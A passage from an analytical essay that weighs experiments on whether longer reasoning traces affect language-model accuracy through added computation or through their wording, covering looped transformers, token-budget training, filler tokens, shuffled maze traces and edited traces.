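Loops test the prediction most cleanly because they have no text that training could change. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small looped transformers the rules of an imaginary machine, such as "in state A, on reading 0, output 1 and move to state B", followed by 32 symbols. The network had to give the machine's state and output after the last symbol. It ran one loop per symbol, and the answer for the nth symbol first appeared at the nth loop.

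Networks trained to give the last answer at loop 32 were right every time at that loop. At loop 33 they were right 61 percent of the time, and at loop 64 only 22 percent.

The researchers then trained other networks by checking the answer for one randomly chosen symbol, still at loop 32. The answer for the fifth symbol appears at loop 5, so these networks had to learn to keep it for another 27 loops. At loop 64 the networks were still right 99.8 percent of the time, although training had never run them past loop 32.

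Varying the depth more during training also helped. In another comparison, networks trained with exactly four extra loops scored 30 percent at loop 64, while networks trained with zero to eight extra loops, also averaging four, scored 86 percent. But the training method that Bansal and colleagues designed to prevent overthinking, which combines random depths with a restriction on which loops the training signal can reach, did not help here. Two of three networks trained this way failed to learn the task properly, and the third fell to 27 percent by loop 96. Random depths without the restriction kept accuracy at 98 percent at loop 64, so the restriction was probably the problem.

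These results confirm that training can remove a decline without changing any words. They also show that N is hard to define. Two groups of networks had the same maximum depth in training, yet beyond that depth one group lost most of its answers and the other kept nearly all of them. The groups differed in what training required them to do with an answer once they had it. How the passes are connected also matters, since Li and colleagues trained TRM and InfiLoop on the same loop schedule and only TRM lost puzzles it had solved.

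Most of the evidence comes from one artificial task, and several of the comparisons use three networks. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) also trained loops at depths sampled separately for each example, up to 20. According to Zhou and Zhang's team, such training can make a network steadier across the depths used in training without making it better at greater depths.

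### Language models trained with a token limit

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. To save money, they usually stop each attempt at a fixed number of tokens, and an attempt that has no answer by then gets no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this limit on three small open models.

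The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, on AIME problems at different limits. The last two rows come from supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate its own correct traces. Both sets of traces were at most about 4,000 tokens long. In one set the model had finished naturally, while in the other the researchers had cut off longer reasoning and made the model answer.

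| Further training | 8,000 tokens (%) | 16,000 (%) | 32,000 (%) | 64,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, limit of 8,000 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Naturally short traces | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Traces cut at 4,000 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

Reinforcement learning greatly raised accuracy at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but above 16,000 the trained models stopped improving and the original model overtook them. This is not a decline with longer reasoning, because no model's accuracy fell as the limit rose. The trained models mostly stopped before using the extra tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a version trained with a limit of 4,000 averaged about 5,000 per answer, while the original averaged 27,000.

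Setlur and colleagues found a similar plateau in existing open models, which barely improved on AIME 2025 between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines a model as extrapolating only if it becomes more accurate with a larger token budget than it was trained on. These models do not meet that definition, but the pure computation account requires only that accuracy does not fall.

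At a limit of 16,000 tokens, two thirds of the original model's attempts ran out of room before it answered. Much of its gain in accuracy at higher limits may come from more attempts finishing, so the steep rise does not show that the model benefits from every extra token it writes.

The last two rows raise the same difficulty as the loop experiments. In the latest round of training, both models learned from traces of at most 4,000 tokens, yet one could still use 64,000 and the other mostly could not. A defender therefore cannot set N to the length of the longest trace in that round. These were single training runs, and the model's earlier training had already taught it to reason for much longer.

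Zavidnyi and colleagues also forced the version with the 4,000-token limit to continue, by removing its answer and adding "Wait" up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, it wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more. Its accuracy did not change on AIME, rose 2.7 points on GPQA and rose 5.0 points on a set of programming problems. (When they kept the limit at 4,000, accuracy fell sharply, presumably because the model ran out of tokens before it could answer again.)

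So a model can continue past its stop signal and its training limit without becoming less accurate. That counts against the simplest form of the training reply, that unfamiliar length alone causes a decline. But the extension was modest, adding about half the usual length on AIME, and Ghosal and colleagues found declines only after much larger extensions.

### Does the training also change the traces?

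Some training does extend the range of lengths over which more reasoning helps. Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in stages, each with harder problems and a larger token budget, up to 16,000 tokens. The model kept improving when they gave it 32,000.

They explain this by what the model learned to write. Suppose a model fails on each attempt with probability p but always recognises a right answer. After k independent attempts, it has failed with probability

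pᵏ

If p is 0.7, ten attempts reduce the chance of failure to about 3 percent. In the earlier two-state model, this is the case a = 0, because the language model never abandons a right answer. A language model that cannot check its work gains little from more attempts.

Setlur and colleagues tested this explanation on two tasks. In the first, a small Llama model had to combine given numbers into an equation that reached a target, a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. After training with budgets of 512 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. In the second, it had to multiply long numbers and was poor at checking its work. Giving it 16 times the budget improved accuracy by at most 2 percent. After the researchers taught it to check its multiplication, it could make use of larger budgets on this task too.

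This suggests that the useful range depends on which steps a model has learned to take. But the traces used to teach it to check were longer than its ordinary ones, so the model may also have gained practice with length.

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens, which kept the context short as the reasoning grew. At the end of each chunk, the software deleted everything except the question, about a hundred tokens from the start of the reasoning, and the last 4,000 tokens. Training allowed 24,000 reasoning tokens in total. The model continued to improve when given more than that in testing, whereas a model with ordinary training at 24,000 tokens levelled off.

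No forward pass had to handle a context longer than about 8,000 tokens, which supports the idea that familiar conditions prevent trouble. The shorter context would also reduce dilution. But the result fits poorly with the pure computation account, because the software discards the old hidden states at each boundary and computes new ones from the tokens it keeps. Results from earlier chunks can reach later ones only through those tokens, so a chunk that ended in 4,000 dots would pass on none of its results. Aghajohari and colleagues report that the model learns to write down the information needed later near the end of a chunk.

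Other training methods have the same problem when used to test the prediction. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to make a model follow requested lengths, and its accuracy rose smoothly as the requested length increased. But the model had presumably learned to fill the extra length with useful steps. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models with only supervised training sometimes kept correcting themselves after a request for the final answer, until they ran out of tokens. The proposed remedy was reinforcement learning, but answers settled at around 350 tokens during that training, so it avoided long runs instead of making the models familiar with them.

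*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) comes closer to isolating the forced continuation. The study used reinforcement learning to train a new token to replace "Wait", and the new token produced larger gains. "Wait" itself may therefore cause some of the harm in forced lengthening. But the new token has no ordinary meaning, so its success is as consistent with a code that only the model uses as with the training reply. The token also changes what the model writes next.

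No published experiment on language models seems to have extended the trained length while keeping the content of the reasoning traces the same, then checked whether accuracy started to decline at a different length.

### Forced length and natural length

Critics who cite declining accuracy can measure it in two ways, each with a weakness. Forcing a model to continue lets them attribute the decline to the extension, but training did not prepare the model for that situation. Letting the model stop on its own avoids this problem, but longer traces often come from attempts that were already going wrong. Evidence from one method does not make up for the weakness of the other, because the two declines may have different causes.

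Wang and Reid use same-plan pairs to try to avoid both problems. The pairs contain no supplied text and leave out many of the attempts that began badly. But the method also excludes cases where a model abandons a good plan, and it cannot test extreme lengths, because the longer trace is only as long as the model naturally makes it. The near-zero effect in most reasoning models is therefore weak evidence about a trace stretched to forty times its usual length.

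Experiments that request a reasoning budget also partly avoid two problems. Struggling on a particular attempt cannot explain a difference in average accuracy between budgets, and the model still chooses its own words. A request to use every token may be unusual, but Claude models also declined on the counting questions when they were told they could stop early. That decline is harder to attribute to unfamiliar lengths than a decline after "Wait" has been inserted a dozen times.

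### Why some tasks and models and not others?

Accuracy begins to decline at different lengths on different tasks. The smallest model Ghosal and colleagues tested was most accurate at about 1,100 tokens on GSM8K and at about 5,000 on MATH-500, so it was losing accuracy on easy problems at lengths where it was still gaining on harder ones. If exceeding a fixed trained length caused the decline, it should begin at about the same length on every task.

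Gema and colleagues' results show the same contrast. With requested budgets, the three Claude models became less accurate on counting questions with distractors and more accurate on zebra puzzles. On the puzzles, two of them became less accurate at intermediate lengths and then recovered at the longest, which is odd if the longest traces were the least familiar. Worked examples stopped the decline in accuracy of most models' grade predictions without any change to their training.

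Gema and colleagues saw no decline on ordinary school arithmetic, but this is a weaker comparison because the traces there were short and may not have reached lengths at which accuracy falls.

A defender can answer that whether a length is familiar to a model depends on the question. Models have probably been trained on many long traces for competition mathematics and few for trivial questions, such as how many games someone owns. This is plausible, and it can be tested by training a model on long traces for trivial questions. But if the content of those traces taught the model to ignore distractors, an improvement would not show that unfamiliar length had been the problem.

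Differences between models are harder to assess because outsiders cannot check whether the companies trained them at different lengths. On counting questions with code distractors, all three Claude models declined and all three OpenAI models improved. With numerical distractors, o3 was steadier than Claude Opus 4, but Gema and colleagues note that it also wrote shorter traces, which is consistent with an effect of length. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forced lengthening left a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about as accurate as before but could make a 70-billion-parameter one less accurate.

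Among the open models in Wang and Reid's test, DeepSeek's own distilled models gained slightly from longer traces with the same plan, but models that other teams had made from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, gained nothing. Their training lengths were presumably similar, so something else must explain the difference.

### When "within trained lengths" is a fair condition

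A defender of the pure computation account may reasonably say that it describes models only in the conditions they were trained for. This restriction is fair if the defender sets the limit from the training record before looking at the accuracy curve. A decline in accuracy at lengths below that limit then counts against the account. The Ouro-Thinking loops may already be such a case, since they began to predict text less accurately before they reached the number of passes used in training.

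The condition makes the account untestable if the decline is the only evidence of where the limit lies. If accuracy falls at 5,000 tokens on one task and 1,100 on another, and N is then set to 5,000 for the first and 1,100 for the second, the account can fit any curve. Inferring N from the decline is hard to avoid with closed models, because their developers rarely disclose how long the training traces were. Even with full records, it is difficult to determine N independently, because models trained at the same maximum length had very different ranges in the loop and token-limit experiments.

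The defender can attribute the decline to an unusual number of positions or passes, because that would affect dots and worked steps alike. Attributing it to unusual text would contradict the account's claim that tokens contribute equally whatever text they form. If "Wait" harms a model because it rarely followed a finished answer in training, or if a long discussion of percentages harms it because counting questions rarely came with one, then the harm depends on which tokens are in the trace.

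Filler tokens would allow a test without this ambiguity. Researchers could train one group of models with up to 100 dots and another with up to 1,000, then test both with several thousand. The filler would be a row of dots in every case, so if accuracy started to fall at a higher number of dots in the second group, the likely reason would be the number of positions used in training.

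## Experiments that fix the length and change the words

Plotting accuracy against trace length cannot settle the dispute, because a longer trace changes more than the number of positions. Compared with a trace of 1,000 tokens, one of 10,000 draws more attention away from the question, gives the model more chances to make mistakes, may exceed the lengths used in training and contains more text that could mislead the model. Any of these differences could lower accuracy.

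Let A(n, w) be a model's accuracy after n reasoning tokens that form the text w. On the strictest pure computation account, the text makes no difference at a given length, so for any two texts w and w′ of n tokens

A(n, w) = A(n, w′)

Both n and w change along an ordinary accuracy curve, so the curve cannot test this equation. Comparing two texts with the same number of tokens can test it, because both give the model the same number of positions. Any difference in accuracy must then come from which tokens the texts contain.

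Some of these experiments ask why reasoning tokens help, and others ask why they harm, which may have a different answer.

### Concise and wordy versions of the same steps

Wang and Reid compared a model's own traces that followed the same plan. They also had either that model or Qwen3-32B rewrite one of the model's traces into concise and wordy versions with the same facts, operations and intermediate values. For a problem in which a man has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest, the concise version is a list of equations, while the wordy one describes each step in full sentences. The researchers replaced the numbers with placeholders so that the model could not copy the result, added "The answer is", and made the model answer immediately.

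This test keeps the steps fixed and changes the length. The wordy version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight benchmarks, under at least one of two methods of checking the rewrites. The gains were typically 1 to 4 points, and many were too small to distinguish from zero. Results outside arithmetic varied much more. On a coin-flipping task, the wordy version lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 20.6 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 16.4.

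The size of the gains also depends on how Wang and Reid decided that two versions contained the same steps. They used a classifier based on the structure of the calculations and, separately, a language model as a judge. The classifier tended to reject wordy versions, while the judge tended to accept them. Gains were three to four times larger with the classifier, and for Qwen3-30B on GSM8K the two methods gave effects in opposite directions (+2.1 and −1.9 points). When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that both methods accepted, the typical effect shrank by about half.

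In a further test, which Wang and Reid call maximum redaction, the advantage of the wordy versions grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size. Hiding numbers does not shorten a trace, so an advantage due to length alone should not have grown. They explain that a concise trace without its numbers is little more than a row of placeholders, while a wordy one still describes what the man bought and gave away. But by their description, the main test already hid every number, so it is unclear what the new test changed apart from the placeholder, the sample and the randomness of the answers. They caution that redacted text is very unlike what models normally read.

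### A hundred words of filler

Wang and Reid write in their abstract that filler of matched length recovered none of the benefit under maximum redaction, but their appendix describes the filler test as a separate experiment in which the numbers stayed visible. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite the reference solutions to GSM8K problems at four lengths, averaging 19 to 285 words, and stop before the last step. In the filler condition, they added fluent text with no reasoning to the shortest version, bringing the total to about 119 words. The real trace closest in length averaged 139 words.

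| Model | Gain from adding filler to the 19-word trace (points) | Advantage of the 139-word trace over filler (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Mistral-7B got about a sixth of the longer trace's benefit from filler, so "none" is a slight overstatement. Still, nineteen words of worked steps raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, while a further hundred words of filler changed it by at most 5 points. In another test, compressing a model's own traces from 300 words to about 27 while keeping the steps caused no detectable loss. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* similarly reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols made little difference.

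These results contradict the claim that tokens help equally whatever text they form, but they don't show that added computation is useless. The steps came from correct solutions and stopped just short of the answer, so the models had little left to compute. Traces from outside a model are also unfamiliar to it, as Wang and Reid's test of 335 rewrites showed, and fluent but irrelevant prose may disrupt its processing more than dots would. Similarly, Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled filler helped less than orderly filler.

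### Traces borrowed from other mazes

The best evidence that traces can help even when they aren't about the problem comes from training experiments. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from the path alone. Others learned to write a trace before the path, recording each cell that a standard search algorithm, A\*, considered and the estimated length of a path through it. A third group learned from shuffled traces, so each maze came with the trace for a different maze. Shuffling left the total number of tokens and the range of trace lengths unchanged.

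Trained on 500,000 mazes of one kind and tested on new ones of the same kind, the models found a valid path this often:

- 10.0 percent after training on paths alone
- 79.9 percent after training on correct traces
- 83.3 percent after training on shuffled traces

With another kind of maze, models trained on correct traces scored 56.2 percent and models trained on shuffled traces scored 89.1 percent. The models trained on shuffled traces still scored higher after further training by reinforcement learning. On the original kind of maze, the model trained on shuffled traces reached 99.5 percent and the one trained on correct traces reached 89.6 percent.

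The shuffled traces had no meaning for the problem to a reader. They also fit poorly with the view of Levy and colleagues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next. During the initial training, a borrowed trace could not record progress through the maze at hand, because the researchers had assigned the traces at random. The model could still have used the extra positions to work on the maze internally, as models do with dots. The pure computation account would predict this, at least for work that a model can do in parallel.

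The borrowed traces may also have improved the training. To predict them, a model has to learn which cells adjoin and how costs add up, which could help it solve any maze. Models trained on paths alone did not get this training. Giving a fourth group of models strings of dots as long as the traces would help separate the effect of this training from that of the extra positions.

When correct and shuffled traces were mixed, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of shuffled traces rose, although the number of tokens stayed the same. This result is hard to explain on either account. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model can learn to rely on its trace or to work without it, but learns neither well when the trace is only sometimes relevant.

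Models also often reached a valid path after an invalid trace. The test for validity was strict. One illegal step invalidated a trace of thousands of tokens, so some of these traces may have been almost entirely sound.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested a different kind of task, in which one agent tried to persuade another, and found that the content of the persuading agent's thinking had little effect. Replacing that thinking with the same number of padding tokens lowered the persuasion rate only from 65.8 to 62.3 percent, and repeating the conclusion instead raised it to 70.9 percent. But the persuasion rate doesn't measure accuracy, and the repeated conclusion may have made the agent argue more insistently.

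### Deleting failed attempts

To explain overthinking, researchers need to change the words in traces that go wrong. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied attempts that a model starts and then abandons. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of steps and mark the abandoned ones. In all ten models they tested, answers to the same question were less likely to be correct when a larger share of their steps had been abandoned. This share was more consistently associated with accuracy than length was.

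Choosing the trace with the smallest share of abandoned steps from 64 attempts raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random pick. The researchers describe this as causal evidence, but they selected among finished traces and didn't change any of them. A model that is having difficulty with a problem will abandon more steps, whether or not those steps do any harm.

Their editing experiment is more informative. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, cut each one off after a failed attempt, and had the model continue from that point eight times. They then repeated this with the failed attempt deleted or replaced by a short summary.

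| Model and attempt edited | Attempt kept (%) | Attempt deleted (%) | Attempt summarised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed attempt | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed attempt | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed attempt | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed attempt | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues found that deleting a failed attempt raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points. The model could write at any length afterwards, so it had room to recover from the abandoned attempt. They conclude that failed attempts bias what the model writes next.

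Deletion also shortens the text, and the researchers did not replace the attempts with filler of equal length, so the improvement could come partly from less dilution. The summaries help a little to separate the effect of length from that of content. For the first failed attempt by gpt-oss-120B, a short summary removed most of the gain, which is hard to attribute to so few extra tokens. In the other three cases, the summary reduced the gain by only 1 to 2 points, which would fit either harm from length or harm from details that the summary left out.

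The choice of traces probably also exaggerates the effect. Every edited trace had ended in a wrong answer, so its failed attempts were more likely than usual to have been harmful. In a successful trace, an abandoned attempt may help by ruling out a bad method.

### Inserting a wrong step

Replacing one step with a wrong one changes the words but barely changes the length. In the experiment with reference solutions, Wang and Reid found that one wrong step lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common knowledge, models that received a corrupted trace scored 9 to 34 points lower than with no trace. The wording of a trace can therefore lower accuracy more than its added positions raise it, at least when the model did not write the trace itself.

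Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied what models do after such an error. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. A model could bypass the error by carrying on as if it were not there, correct it explicitly, or propagate it to a wrong answer. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

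| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Error propagated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9 | 40.9 |

On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers and operators led to wrong answers 64.5 percent of the time, while misleading statements did so only 18.6 percent of the time. Task difficulty cannot explain this gap, since the problems were the same. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, and adding one to a number did nearly as much damage as doubling it.

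The figure for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole is probably too high. Jia and Mu had two people review 500 cases. In a random sample from these tasks, the reviewers found propagated errors in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent in the original labels. The automatic scoring had missed some right answers that were words or letters and counted them as wrong. The division between bypassed and corrected errors is even less reliable. Among cases without propagation, the share labelled as bypassed ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions given to the language model labelling them.

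The increase with difficulty is to be expected if a model can solve easy problems using its hidden states alone but depends on written results in long chains of steps. Errors inserted early also propagated more often than late ones (33.5 versus 22.5 percent), partly because more steps followed them.

This makes the declines on simple counting questions harder for the content account to explain. A single line about a 13 percent probability should do little harm to a model that can immediately work out that the answer is 2. But a model that writes such a line itself and returns to it repeatedly over thousands of tokens may be affected differently from one given a single planted mistake. Jia and Mu also found much less error propagation in a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1. In that experiment they altered the solution that follows the reasoning trace, so the model may still have been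 able to use correct results from its earlier reasoning.

### Crossing the words with the length

Planting errors shows that words can lower accuracy, but not that they cause the decline seen as reasoning gets longer. To test that, researchers would have to vary the words and the length in the same experiment. They could take a task on which longer reasoning has already lowered accuracy, such as the counting questions with distractors, and give the same model three kinds of text before it answers:

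- reasoning that the model wrote itself
- neutral filler, such as dots or an orderly counting sequence
- text that dwells on the distractor without stating a wrong answer

Each kind of text would appear at the same lengths, for example 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer because texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. The researchers could generate one long trace per question and cut it at each length, between steps, so that the long traces do not come disproportionately from attempts where the model was struggling. All conditions would end with the same request for an answer.

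The table gives the predictions for accuracy as length increases, taking each reply in the form that would save the pure computation account.

| Explanation | Self-written reasoning | Neutral filler | Distracting text | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content account | falls if the trace takes up the distractor | stays level | falls most | wrong answers use the distractor |
| Noise | falls | falls about as much | falls about as much | wrong answers scatter, and voting removes most of them |
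| Dilution by number | falls | falls about as much | falls about as much | repeating the question just before the answer helps in all three |
| Unfamiliar length | falls past the trained length | falls past the same length | falls past the same length | training on longer runs delays the fall in all three |

Distracting text would also do the most harm if similar tokens competed for attention, which is one version of the dilution reply, or if errors spread through the text, which is one version of the noise reply. But anyone who gives either version has already conceded that it matters which tokens a model writes.

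Suppose accuracy with self-written reasoning fell from 96 percent at 1,000 tokens to 82 percent at 16,000, while accuracy with filler fell from 96 to 92. Length alone would account for 4 of the 14 points lost, and the words for the other 10:

(96 − 82) − (96 − 92) = 10

This subtraction assumes that filler doesn't help the model. If the extra positions do help, the 4-point fall understates the harm from length.

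The filler condition would also test whether a model can be distracted without writing out its reasoning. If its hidden states keep drawing on the 13 percent in the prompt, a long row of dots should lead to wrong answers that use the 13, just as written reasoning does. If the dots leave accuracy unchanged, silent distraction becomes a much less plausible explanation.

Unfamiliar text is harder to rule out, since models rarely see thousands of dots in training. To address this, researchers could compare two traces of equal length that the same model wrote in separate attempts at the same question, only one of which discusses the distractor. They could cut both traces before any answer appears and have the model answer from each. Supplying the traces as finished text should not matter much, because Wang and Reid found that a model's predictions were nearly the same whether it received a trace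 all at once or one token at a time.

No published experiment seems to have used this full design. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They inserted one of four kinds of text at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue: vague rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution. All four lowered the accuracy of models distilled from DeepSeek R1, by as much as 92 percent of its original level. Vague rambling did less harm than full traces about other questions, even though the models could identify unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked. In 28 of 30 failures the researchers read, the largest model continued in the style of the unrelated text.

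That ordering favours the content account, but the texts also differed in length. The rambling was short, while the unrelated reasoning could be a complete trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues shortened two kinds of text to 10, 33 and 66 percent of their length, but did not match either kind to the rambling in length. Their example of rambling also ends with a statement that the answer follows, which may lead a model to answer too soon. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), neutral random text did little damage wherever it appeared in the trace, and three models distilled from R1 scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the study's measure of robustness for logic problems. Neither study used a task on which the models' own reasoning becomes less accurate as it gets longer.
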